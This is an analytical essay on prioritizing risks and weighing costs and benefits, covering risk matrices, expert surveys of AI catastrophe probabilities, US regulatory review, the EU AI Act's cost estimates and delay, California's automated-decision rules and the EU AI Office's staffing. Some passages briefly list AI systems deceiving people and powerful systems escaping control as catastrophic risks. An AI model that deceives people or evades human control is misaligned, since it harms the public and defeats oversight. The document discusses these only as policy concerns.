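The staff deliberately did not assess how much each risk could be reduced or at what cost. This kept the project manageable and made it less threatening to the participants, since ranking risks did not directly imply that any office should give up its budget. Morgenstern admitted that without this information nobody could be certain that moving money toward the larger risks would help, though he strongly suspected it would. He assumed that returns diminish within each program, and that the first steps against any large,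 neglected risk are very cost-effective, even if they are only research or public education.

That second assumption is plausible for radon, since a homeowner who learns about it can test the house. It is much less plausible for global warming, because leaflets would have done little to slow it.

The EPA's outside advisers reviewed the study three years later in *Reducing Risk* (1990), the work of 39 scientists, engineers and managers. The report recommended that the agency target "opportunities for the greatest risk reduction", which is close to the rule of comparing expected benefits. But another of its ten recommendations was to focus the budget on the most serious risks, which is different advice when a serious risk is hard to reduce.

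### The British grid

National risk registers do for emergencies roughly what the EPA staff did for pollution. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (July 2026) covers 95 risks. For each one, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then score the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact, and place it on a grid.

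In the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the likelihood bands are below 0.2 percent, 0.2 to 1 percent, 1 to 5 percent, 5 to 25 percent, and above 25 percent. The impact score reflects the most severe consequences across seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, essential services and the economy. Experts from industry, charities and universities challenge the assessments.

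A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, in which up to half the population falls ill, scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. A failure of the drinking water supply is in the same square of the grid, after officials raised its impact score in this edition. The grid cannot show which risk is bigger, because one risk in that square could be five times as likely as another and do far more damage.

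Officials also score the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years but that of deliberate attacks over two, because attackers' plans change faster. A cyberattack with a 12 percent chance of happening in two years scores 4 for likelihood. At the same rate, it would have about a 27 percent chance over five years and score 5.

AI does not fit easily into this scheme. The UK government classes it as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, and covers it with 25 others in its *Chronic risks analysis*. That category suits a slow loss of jobs better than an AI system that does most of its damage in a few weeks. Officials who assess sudden emergencies must also consider how AI could make them worse, for instance by automating cyberattacks. The new register also includes a "digital resilience failure", based on the worldwide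 outage that a faulty CrowdStrike update caused in July 2024.

The grid works reasonably well for preparing to respond to emergencies. Many emergencies have the same consequences, so the government keeps stockpiles and response teams that would help in any of them. Planning these requires only a rough idea of what could happen. But according to the guide, businesses and local planners can also prioritize their actions by the scores, which is a much more demanding use.

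### What is wrong with the grid

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed risk matrices mathematically and found that a typical one may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can also rank hazards in the wrong order. Suppose an impact score of 4 covers losses of £1 billion to £10 billion and a score of 5 covers anything larger. A 24 percent chance of losing £9 billion is an expected loss of about £2.2 billion. A 6 percent chance of losing £11 billion scores higher, even though the expected loss is £660 million.

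Grids do worst when the most severe hazards are also the rarest. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75. A simple grid divides each scale at 0.5 and rates a hazard as medium if one of the numbers is high and as low if neither is. A hazard with a frequency of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 is then medium, although the product is only 0.09. One with a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is low, although the product is 0.14. In this example every medium hazard has a smaller product than every low one, so a manager would set priorities better by choosing at random than by using the grid.

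Severe hazards are often the rarest, because people work hardest to prevent them. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, therefore tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were indeed rarer, but the grid still sorted them correctly into low and medium risks. It made mistakes only when the researchers added four invented infections that followed the same trend. But it gave the same low rating to real infections whose risks differed a thousandfold. The researchers concluded that people should keep using grids to inform decisions but not to drive them.

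Cox's most important objection when it comes to dividing a budget is that the categories leave out cost and how far a measure can reduce the risk. More precise estimates of likelihood and impact would not fix this. On the British scale, risk A, with its 10 percent probability, would score 4 for likelihood and risk B, at 1 percent, would score no more than 3, yet spending the $20 million on B did nearly five times as much good as spending it on A.

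The same mistake appears in some official advice that doesn't use a grid. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an international standard, ISO 31000, that advises organizations to divide their efforts in proportion to expected harm. Under that rule, about $18.2 million of the $20 million would go to risk A, where each dollar prevents 50 cents of loss.

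### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

Saeri and colleagues also carried out one of the largest recent surveys of AI risk. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk over three rounds, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy, by late 2030.

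The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as they were. The average estimate was 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to deceive people or design weapons, and 16.6 percent for competition that leads developers or countries to release unsafe systems. If governments and companies instead took what the survey called pragmatic precautions, the experts still put five of the risks above 10 percent and all 24 above 5 percent.

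The 24 risks overlap a great deal, so treating them as independent would overstate the total chance of a catastrophe. For example, a virus that someone designed with AI could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. If the risks were independent and each had only a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 71 percent, even with the precautions. The experts may also have given higher answers because they rated the risks one at a time and never had to make the total plausible.

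The definition of a catastrophe is also very broad. At the transport department's $14.2 million per life, a million deaths equal a loss of $14.2 trillion, which is 142 times the financial threshold of $100 billion. Two experts could both answer 10 percent while one was imagining a pandemic and the other large losses at banks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They also describe the results as summaries of what experts believe, which may differ from how often such events would happen. The margin they give for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 percent, applies to the panel's average, so the experts' individual answers must have varied more widely.

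Estimates of the chance of human extinction are lower, as they should be, since a million deaths is only about one eight-thousandth of the world's population. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament in which participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent. Ord's figure for AI was 10 percent, and Jones used 1 percent as a benchmark. For a loss of $10 trillion, the expected loss is $100 billion at 1 percent and $1 trillion at 10 percent.

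More surveys may not narrow this range, because the experts are not all estimating the probability of the same thing. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, compare AI with new medicines. Doctors who worry that a drug will damage the liver know what liver damage looks like and need only find out how often the drug causes it. With advanced AI, nobody can yet list everything that might go wrong, so experts who judge only by past events will miss new kinds of harm.

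Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already have to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, one of which specifies a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, the amount of radioactive cesium in it, and the wind direction. The underwriters should work independently of the writers, because someone who writes a convincing scenario may come to believe it. Having to explain each step can also show that a disaster is implausible, so the method could lower some estimates as well as raise others. The estimates would still depend on judgment, but everyone would be judging the same event.

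The survey's two scenarios also give some indication of how much the experts thought precautions would achieve. With precautions, the estimated chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 percent to above 10 percent, a reduction of less than 54 percent. For competition among developers, the chance fell from 16.6 percent to between 5 and 10 percent, a reduction of 40 to 70 percent. These are large effects, but they assume that governments and companies take the precautions. The estimates also apply to a whole package of precautions, so a regulator cannot use them to choose among audits, safety standards and liability laws.

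IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years is intolerable under many risk-governance frameworks and would normally trigger mandatory precautions. A risk at that level is a reasonable signal to start looking for a remedy, but it doesn't help identify one.

### Which measures look promising?

Another Delphi study comes closest to a direct answer. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts in AI technology and policy about 11 categories of legal and policy measure, over three rounds in January and February 2025.

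The panel considered most categories of measures to be of uncertain desirability and feasibility, and became more skeptical about feasibility as the study went on. It saw the most promise in incentives to find and disclose risks and in voluntary safety standards, and the least in mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do what. The panel thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures in the next five to ten years.

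The published scores for effectiveness come from a secondhand summary, ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026). It gives averages of 3.3 for measures aimed at AI developers, 3.0 for those aimed at users who mean no harm, and 2.3 for those aimed at malicious users. The order makes sense, because a terrorist is unlikely to follow a voluntary standard. But the summary omits the scale and gives the number of experts as 16 instead of 24, so the scores deserve little weight.

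Romanosky and colleagues suggest improving disclosure with measures such as well-structured programs for reporting flaws and legal safe harbors, which protect researchers who test a system in good faith from lawsuits and prosecution. Neither measure requires federal involvement, and both would probably be cheap, though reporting a flaw improves safety only if the developer then fixes it.

A more basic weakness of voluntary standards is that a company that adopts a strict one bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to other people. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts thought that governments and the developers of general-purpose AI were most responsible for dealing with the risks, but that users and the general public were most vulnerable to them. Competition between developers, which the experts rated among the highest risks, makes this weakness worse.

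A panel of 24 is also too small to support fine distinctions. If 60 percent of 24 randomly chosen experts favored a measure, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way, and these experts were not a random sample. The gap between the most and least promising categories is more credible than the order of those in the middle. A panel from the European Union or China, where governments have different powers over companies, might well have ranked even the extremes differently.

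The bigger difficulty is that a measure's desirability and feasibility are not the same as its effect. Suppose mandatory audits would remove 30 percent of a risk if they were in force, but have only a 10 percent chance of becoming law. Voluntary standards would remove 5 percent and have an 80 percent chance of working as intended. The expected reductions are 3 percent for the audits and 4 percent for the standards, so the standards look better. If the audits' chance of becoming law rises to 20 percent, their expected reduction doubles to 6 percent and they look better than the standards, even though they would still remove the same 30 percent once in force.

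Feasibility also depends on who is in power, and the panel met in the weeks around President Trump's second inauguration. Its view of what was feasible in early 2025 may already be out of date, and some of its growing skepticism may have been a reaction to the news at the time.

The American panel's low opinion of mandatory audits is also compatible with the experiment in Gujarat, where plants polluted less after researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors. The experiment measured the effect of better audits after a regulator had agreed to them, while the panel was partly judging whether anyone would agree to them.

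A better survey would separate how well a policy would work from how likely it is to be implemented. In a protocol that RAND developed with the University of Southern California, experts rate the effectiveness and implementability of each policy over three rounds, and a statistical test identifies where they agree. An analyst could estimate r from the effectiveness ratings and s from the implementability ratings, then revise s after an election without re-estimating r.

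### Multiplying two disputed numbers

Experts disagree about both the probability of an AI disaster and the effect of measures against it, and estimating a measure's expected benefit requires multiplying the two. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $10 trillion. Experts' estimates of its probability range from 1 to 10 percent, and so do their estimates of r × s, the share of the risk that a program can be expected to remove. The expected benefit is then $1 billion using the lowest estimates and $100 billion using the highest, a hundredfold difference.

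The extremes are less likely than that suggests, because the true values would both have to be at the same end of their ranges. If each range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, the errors are unrelated, and each estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the widths combine like the short sides of a right triangle:

√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 powers of ten, or a factor of about 26

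The 90 percent range for the benefit is then about $2 billion to $51 billion. A $1 billion program would be a safe choice, and a $60 billion program would be a poor one. The calculation would be of little help in judging a $10 billion program, because that cost falls well inside the range.

Learning more about a measure's effect is usually a better way to narrow the range of estimates than learning more about the disaster's probability. When a government compares two measures against the same disaster, as it did with cockpit doors and air marshals, it doesn't have to settle how likely the disaster is, but it still has to estimate what each measure achieves. A developer can also test whether a safeguard stops people from misusing a model, but no test can directly measure the chance of a catastrophe.

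The average estimate of the benefit also depends on whether the experts who see a large risk expect the program to have a large or a small effect. Suppose half the experts think the risk is 10 percent but that the program would remove only 1 percent of it, because such a dangerous technology would be hard to control. The other half think the risk is 1 percent and that the program would remove 10 percent of it. The two halves disagree on both numbers, but each puts the benefit at $10 billion. If instead the experts who see a large risk also expect a large effect, one half puts the benefit at $100 billion and the other at $1 billion, for an average of $50.5 billion.

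Multiplying the panel's average answers, 5.5 percent to each question, gives about $30 billion in both cases, which is three times the correct figure in one case and two-fifths too low in the other. Anyone who multiplies a probability from one panel by an effect from another can make the same error. Surveys should therefore put both questions to the same people, and analysts should multiply each person's answers before averaging them.

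## Official cost-benefit assessments of AI rules

Before adopting a major rule, governments often have to publish an assessment of its costs and benefits. For an AI rule, officials would ideally estimate how likely the harm is, how much of it the rule would prevent, and what the rule would cost. In practice, they have put figures on the costs but described most of the benefits in words.

### How the White House reviews rules

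A federal agency that wants to issue a major rule drafts the text and an economic analysis, then sends both to OIRA. OIRA's staff check the analysis, consult other departments and often press for changes. The agency publishes the proposal, collects public comments, revises the rule and sends it to OIRA again. Once the rule is final, companies and others it harms can challenge it in court.

Agencies must prepare a full analysis if a rule is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year. President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023, and President Trump reversed the change in 2025. Trump also extended OIRA review to independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices.

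Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, OMB's guide to these analyses, an agency should explain why the rule is needed, describe what would happen without it, compare several alternatives and express as many effects as possible in money. If an important benefit can't be valued in money, the agency should calculate how large it would have to be for the rule to break even. For rules with effects above $1 billion a year, the agency should also use probabilities to analyze the uncertainty in its estimates. An agency can therefore follow the circular without claiming to know the exact benefits of an AI rule.

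In November 2023 OMB revised Circular A-4, replacing the discount rates of 3 and 7 percent with a main rate of 2 percent. Preventing harm 30 years from now counts for about four times as much at 2 percent as at 7 percent. The revision also let agencies give more weight to effects on poorer people and made it easier to count effects abroad. On January 31, 2025, Trump ordered OMB to withdraw the revision and bring back the 2003 version.

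The same order requires an agency that proposes a new rule to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal and to offset the new rule's costs with the savings. Rules on national security and a few other subjects are exempt. Because the offset counts only costs, the net benefit depends on which rules the agency repeals. Suppose it adopts the measure against risk B, which costs $20 million and prevents an expected $48 million of loss, and repeals ten rules that cost $2 million each. If each repealed rule was preventing $1 million of harm, the repeals add a net gain of $10 million. If each was preventing $5 million, the repeals cause a net loss of $30 million, which exceeds the $28 million gained from the new measure. Livermore noted the same weakness in the two-for-one order from Trump's first term, which did not require agencies to maximize net benefits.

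### Risks that no agency proposes to regulate

OIRA's staff can improve or stop a rule that an agency has proposed, but they rarely ask whether the agency should have proposed a different one. Livermore considers this the main reason cost-benefit analysis has had so little influence on policy toward catastrophic risks. Courts don't correct this, because nobody can overturn a rule by showing that the agency could have done more good with an unrelated one. An agency that ignores a risk usually doesn't have to write an analysis.

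Livermore expects agencies to neglect catastrophes more than other risks. No agency has clear responsibility for advanced AI. Most of the people a global catastrophe would harm are foreigners or not yet born, so they can't vote in American elections. Officials and voters also find very small probabilities hard to think about. An annual chance of 1 in a million looks negligible over a presidential term, but it comes to about 5 percent over 50,000 years.

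His remedy is a Catastrophic Risk Review. The president would order it, OIRA would coordinate it, and an interagency group would look for worthwhile measures that nobody was pursuing, taking public comments at least once. The group could recommend new rules, legislation, or research funding. After clearing the backlog, it would repeat the review from time to time.

OIRA has done something similar on a smaller scale. Under President George W. Bush, it sent agencies a dozen public "prompt letters" suggesting action. One asked OSHA to look into requiring defibrillators in workplaces, and another urged the Food and Drug Administration to go ahead with trans fat labels on food. Livermore thinks the letters probably produced or sped up some important rules, but admits that answering them may have taken agencies away from better projects. He also warns that OIRA is already understaffed and would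 need more money for the new review.

Defenders of the present system worry more about agencies that regulate too much. The economist William Niskanen argued that agency heads seek ever larger budgets and powers. Other economists point out that established companies may welcome rules that keep out competitors. If agencies proposed every worthwhile rule along with many bad ones, OIRA would only have to remove the bad ones.

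Livermore replies that a bigger budget does little for an official's pay and attracts unwelcome attention from Congress. Companies often lobby against rules, and new rules face years of paperwork and lawsuits that an agency avoids by doing nothing. The record on older hazards gives each side some support. The arsenic rule that cost more than $90 million per life saved on Morrall's figures looks like overregulation, while the EPA's low effort on indoor radon looks like neglect. One agency can make both mistakes, and reviewing its proposals one at a time will not reveal the hazards it neglects.

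A Catastrophic Risk Review would still depend on rough guesses about what each measure achieves, but it would cover risks that now get no analysis.

### What the EU expected the AI Act to cost

The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets credit. When the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, officials estimated that complying would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop. An outside check, which only some systems would need, would add €3,000 to €7,500. Companies using a system would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight where appropriate.

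To estimate the total compliance cost, officials started from a high forecast of €65 billion of AI investment in 2025. They assumed that compliance would add 4 to 5 percent to the cost of a high-risk system, and that 5 to 15 percent of systems would count as high-risk. This gave a cost of €100 million to €500 million in 2025, plus about €100 million for outside checks. The total excluded the cost of human oversight.

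A few months later, Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, put the cost at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent. Mueller wrote the report for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposal.

Both estimates drew on a study that the Commission ordered from the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consulting firms. The study estimated the cost of meeting five requirements for an average AI system.

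| Requirement | Cost per system | In the Commission's total? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | €2,763 | Yes |
| Documentation | €4,390 | Yes |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Yes |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 | No, because companies should already do this |
| Human oversight | €7,764 a year | No, because users pay for it |

The five costs add up to about €29,300, or 17 percent of €170,000. The Commission's officials counted only the first three and subtracted about a third for work that companies would do anyway. Mueller appears to have applied the full 17 percent to all AI. One forecast was that Europe would invest €182 billion in AI from 2021 to 2025, and 17 percent of that is €31 billion.

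CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) rightly argued that the €31 billion estimate was far too high. It objected that most AI would not be high-risk, and that the 17 percent figure applied only to a company that met none of the requirements already. If 10 percent of systems are high-risk, the same calculation gives €3.1 billion over five years, and less if companies already meet some of the requirements.

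Small companies still had reason to worry, because the Act requires makers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing and checking products. CEPS estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Commission staff said in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that the Commission left this cost out of its estimate because most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system. For a start-up without one, the upper setup figure is about 50 times the official cost of compliance per system. Mueller said his estimate included quality management, but 17 percent of the investment forecast gives €31 billion without it.

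The total cost also depends on how many systems count as high-risk. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, questioned the 10 percent figure and asked the Parliament to order a substitute assessment. If the true share were 30 percent, the total cost would triple. But the rules would also cover three times as many systems, so the larger total would not by itself make them less cost-effective.

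### Benefits that nobody counted

The European Commission's internal reviewers, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected the first draft of the assessment in December 2020, partly because it did not show clearly what the regulated companies would pay. They approved a second draft in March 2021 but still complained that it did not justify its cost figures. The Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) reproduces the draft's table of benefits, which lists "Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" as "Not quantifiable".

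Officials scored their policy options with plus signs. A rule for high-risk systems alone got fewer plus signs for safety and rights than a rule for all AI. The broader rule would cost around €3 billion in 2025, at least €2.5 billion more than the narrower one, but the scores don't show how much harm the extra money would prevent. The officials chose the narrower rule and added voluntary codes of conduct for other systems. That was probably sensible, since those systems were less dangerous, but the assessment gave neither a probability of harm nor a chance that the rules would work.

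They could have calculated a break-even value. Suppose a hiring tool costs €30,000 to keep in line with the Act over three years, including €20,000 for human oversight. If the rules have a 50 percent chance of working and would then remove 20 percent of the harm, they pay for themselves when

€30,000 / (0.5 × 0.2) = €300,000

or more of harm would otherwise be expected. If the tool screens 60,000 applicants in that time, this is €5 per applicant. Officials could then have asked whether unfair rejections by such tools do that much damage on average, counting the lost wages of the few people who miss a job because of them.

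Compliance costs are also only part of the total cost. The UK Government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* notes that the EU study left out higher consumer prices, changes in trust and market uncertainty, among other effects. According to ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), the €31 billion estimate also excluded the investment and entrepreneurs that Europe might lose. Some of these effects would make the Act look worse, but others would make it look better, since more trust, for example, could lead more people to use AI.

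### The postponement of 2026

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. By late 2025, national governments were late in appointing the authorities that would enforce them, and the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were not ready. The Commission proposed a delay that November, and the EU adopted an amended version on June 29, 2026. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, stand-alone systems such as hiring software now have until December 2, 2027, and AI built into products has until August 2, 2028.

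Some of the changes made the rules stricter. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists a new ban, effective December 2026, on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission prepared no separate impact assessment for the changes because it considered them technical. The Commission did estimate that they would save up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of this, €222.75 million, would come from no longer requiring companies to make sure their staff understand AI, or €1,000 for each of about 222,750 companies. Changing the timetable accounted for €68 million to €204 million. These figures describe the original proposal, which Parliament and the member states changed before adopting it. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses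 grow* (2025) gives a larger saving of €5 billion by 2029, but that figure also covers data and cybersecurity rules.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates some savings in detail, such as €148,500 a year from letting some companies skip an entry in an EU database. It acknowledges that the new timetable could delay the protection of people's rights, but calls this "proportionate" without giving a figure. Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch told Euronews (2025) that someone could be refused a loan because of a biased AI model without ever knowing it.

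The savings from the new timetable equal 15 to 45 cents a year for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents. If the rules would have prevented harm worth more than that, the delay causes a net loss. The break-even value may be lower still, because the delay only postpones many of the companies' costs.

The Commission still had a reasonable case for waiting. Companies would have paid more to comply without standards and might have done the wrong things, and there would have been no authorities to catch those that did nothing. In the terms used for risks A and B, *s* would have been low and *C* high, so the delay may have given up little protection. But the Commission made this case only in words, when it could have given a rough range for each quantity.

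The figures left out the Act's benefits, so they showed only costs when the Commission proposed the Act and only savings when it proposed to postpone part of it. This distorted both decisions in the same way, because leaving out benefits makes any rule look worse than no rule, however much harm the rule prevents.

### California's shrinking estimate

In November 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency proposed rules on automated decisions, cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments. It expected the package to cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year, including $834 million for the rules on automated decisions. Those rules covered software that made important decisions, for instance about hiring or lending, or helped people make them. They also covered some targeted advertising.

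Businesses, some legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom objected to the cost. In May 2025 the agency narrowed the rules to software that wholly or largely replaces human judgment, and dropped the advertising provisions. Its estimate of the first-year cost of the automated-decision rules fell 83 percent, from $834 million to $143 million. The agency also expected 90 percent of the businesses originally covered to be exempt. If both figures are right, the average cost for each business still covered rose by about 70 percent, so the savings came entirely from covering fewer businesses.

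A lower total cost doesn't show that the final version is more cost-effective. If the exempted software would have caused 83 percent of the harm, the rules prevent as much harm per dollar as before. If it would have caused only 20 percent, the agency removed most of the cost and kept most of the benefit. The agency would need to estimate the harm from each kind of software to know which case is closer to the truth. The change could also encourage companies to keep an employee who approves whatever the software recommends, since the rules no longer cover software that only assists a person.

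The agency estimated that the package would reduce losses from cybercrime by $1.5 billion in the first year and by $66.3 billion in 2036, mainly through the cybersecurity audits. The 2036 estimate is so large that a modest error in the assumed effect of an audit would change it by more than the whole cost of the automated-decision rules. The agency described benefits of those rules, such as less discrimination and more control over personal information, but did not give them a monetary value or estimate any probability of harm or success.

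### Lost innovation and lost security

Critics of AI regulation argue that the largest loss comes from products that are never developed, which even a complete list of compliance costs would leave out. The Cato Institute's *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025) argues that strict rules prevent some products from ever appearing, such as new drugs, tutoring programs and factory robots. This loss is easy to overlook, like the loss from delaying a medicine. The paper recommends that states first check what their existing laws cover, and that they let companies test products under lighter rules.

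The paper cites forecasts from Goldman Sachs and other financial institutions that AI could raise world output by 2 to 10 percent within a few years. A 2 percent gain in American GDP would be worth about $620 billion a year, so delaying all of it by one month would cost about $52 billion, far more than any compliance estimate for the AI Act or California's rules. But few rules would delay all of AI's benefits. A company that has to test a new model for another month can keep selling the old one, so its customers miss only the new model's improvements during that month.

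The evidence that regulation has already had such effects is weaker. Cato points out that the seven largest American technology companies are worth 20 times as much as Europe's top seven, and blames the gap on Europe's cautious rules. But the American lead began long before the AI Act, and American companies also have a larger single market and easier access to investors. The paper does not estimate how much innovation any particular AI law would prevent.

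Removing rules can also cause harm that is easy to overlook. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the case for giving up AI safety rules to stay ahead of rival countries holds only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies down substantially, and getting ahead adds more to national security than weaker oversight takes away.

Abiri doubts all three. On a popular ranking of chatbots, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although American companies had about ten times as much AI computing power and far more private investment. He also argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, though much of the research on this effect concerns environmental regulation. Without checks on what models can do, more people could get help with biological weapons or large-scale disinformation,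 and a country could deploy powerful systems it can't control.

People can cite a small American lead in AI to argue for or against rules that slow development. If the United States is only a few months ahead, a rule that delays it by three months could eliminate its lead. Abiri argues that a lead of a few months will disappear anyway, so it isn't worth a permanent loss of safety. The two sides disagree about how much a country could do with a brief lead, which chatbot rankings don't measure. Parrack argues that America's real strength is its computing power, which implies that a narrow gap in model quality may understate its lead.

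Both kinds of hidden cost belong in the same calculation:

Net benefit of removing a rule = compliance costs saved + benefits that arrive sooner − expected losses the rule would have prevented

Cato focuses on the second term and Abiri on the third. Neither gives a probability, so an official could accept much of both arguments and still not know whether to keep a particular rule.

### Could cost-benefit review block rules for frontier AI?

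Congress and state legislatures can pass AI laws without OIRA review, which federal agencies cannot avoid so easily. An agency rule requiring developers to test frontier models before release could fail at several stages.

OIRA is unlikely to stop an AI rule because of its cost-benefit analysis alone. In the past, agencies have withdrawn about 6 percent of rules during OIRA's review, some of them for political reasons. Many agencies write the analysis after deciding what the rule will be, and it often lacks the detail to show how strict the rule should be. Presidents can usually get the rules they want through review, and they can stop rules they oppose even when the analysis is good.

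The ten-for-one order may be a greater obstacle, because an agency that is new to AI has hardly any old rules to offer for repeal, unlike one that has regulated factories for 50 years. Officials might avoid the order by treating a rule about dangerous AI capabilities as a matter of national security.

Courts rarely examine an economic analysis closely. They normally ask whether the agency gave a sensible reason for its choices, and have accepted benefits described only in words. One court upheld a rule on collecting data to help prevent financial crises even though the agency had not quantified the rule's benefits. But in 1991 a federal appeals court overturned the EPA's asbestos bans, partly because the agency had not properly considered cheaper alternatives. In 2011 another struck down a rule on shareholder elections because it found the Securities and Exchange Commission's economic analysis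 inadequate.

A lack of legal authority is a bigger risk to an AI rule than a flawed cost-benefit analysis. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. An agency that based a frontier AI rule on an old consumer protection or trade statute could lose in court before a judge considered the rule's costs and benefits.

Where a cost-benefit assessment does affect the decision, a single assumption could decide its result. Suppose testing costs $3 billion over ten years and guards against a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, and the agency expects testing to remove 10 percent of the risk, after allowing for the chance that it fails. The rule breaks even if the disaster has a 3 percent chance of happening in those ten years. If an opponent adds $52 billion for delaying all of AI's benefits by a month, the break-even probability rises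 to 55 percent. If testing delays only a hundredth of those benefits, the break-even probability is about 3.5 percent. An agency would therefore need good evidence about how long testing delays a release and what customers lose by waiting, and much of that evidence belongs to the companies it wants to regulate.

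## The staff and budgets of AI regulators, and how they are used

The companies that build frontier AI hold most of the evidence about what their models can do and what a safety test would cost them. A government that wants this evidence needs staff who know what to ask for and can tell when an answer is incomplete. The European Union employs some such staff in an office with legal powers. The American and British bodies lack these powers and mostly test models that companies agree to share.

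### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT. Its enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the office can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that it can also cut off a company's access to the EU market.

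The AI Office's safety unit, which evaluates models, had 36 staff when enforcement of the EU AI Act began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission had given a slightly higher count in June, when it told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). At the end of July, it announced another 38 people to monitor AI companies. If they had all joined the safety unit, its staff would have roughly doubled, but the New York Times still counted about 40 there in late September, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

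The EU AI Office has grown slowly. In May 2024, the plan was for it to have more than 140 staff when it opened that June (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). In autumn 2025 it had only about 125. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the slow hiring to low pay, a hiring process that takes months, and a rule that staff must be EU citizens. Recent job postings offered $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant the following autumn.

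Expertise therefore seems scarcer than money, which in Weinstein and Zeckhauser's terms means that it has a higher shadow price. Permission to pay more or to hire foreigners might help the office more than a larger budget under the present pay and hiring rules.

Eight think tanks and dozens of experts want the Commission to increase the enforcement team from 36 people to 160 by 2030, according to the Czech site AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). If each of the 124 extra people cost €200,000 a year, including overheads, the total would be about €25 million a year. That is more than half of the office's budget, which Transformer put at €46.5 million, but far less than the €600 million the office could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

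The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies (GRIP, *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*). The new powers mattered because larger providers had hesitated to share information voluntarily, as an official admitted in Bertuzzi (2026), *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*. In November the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

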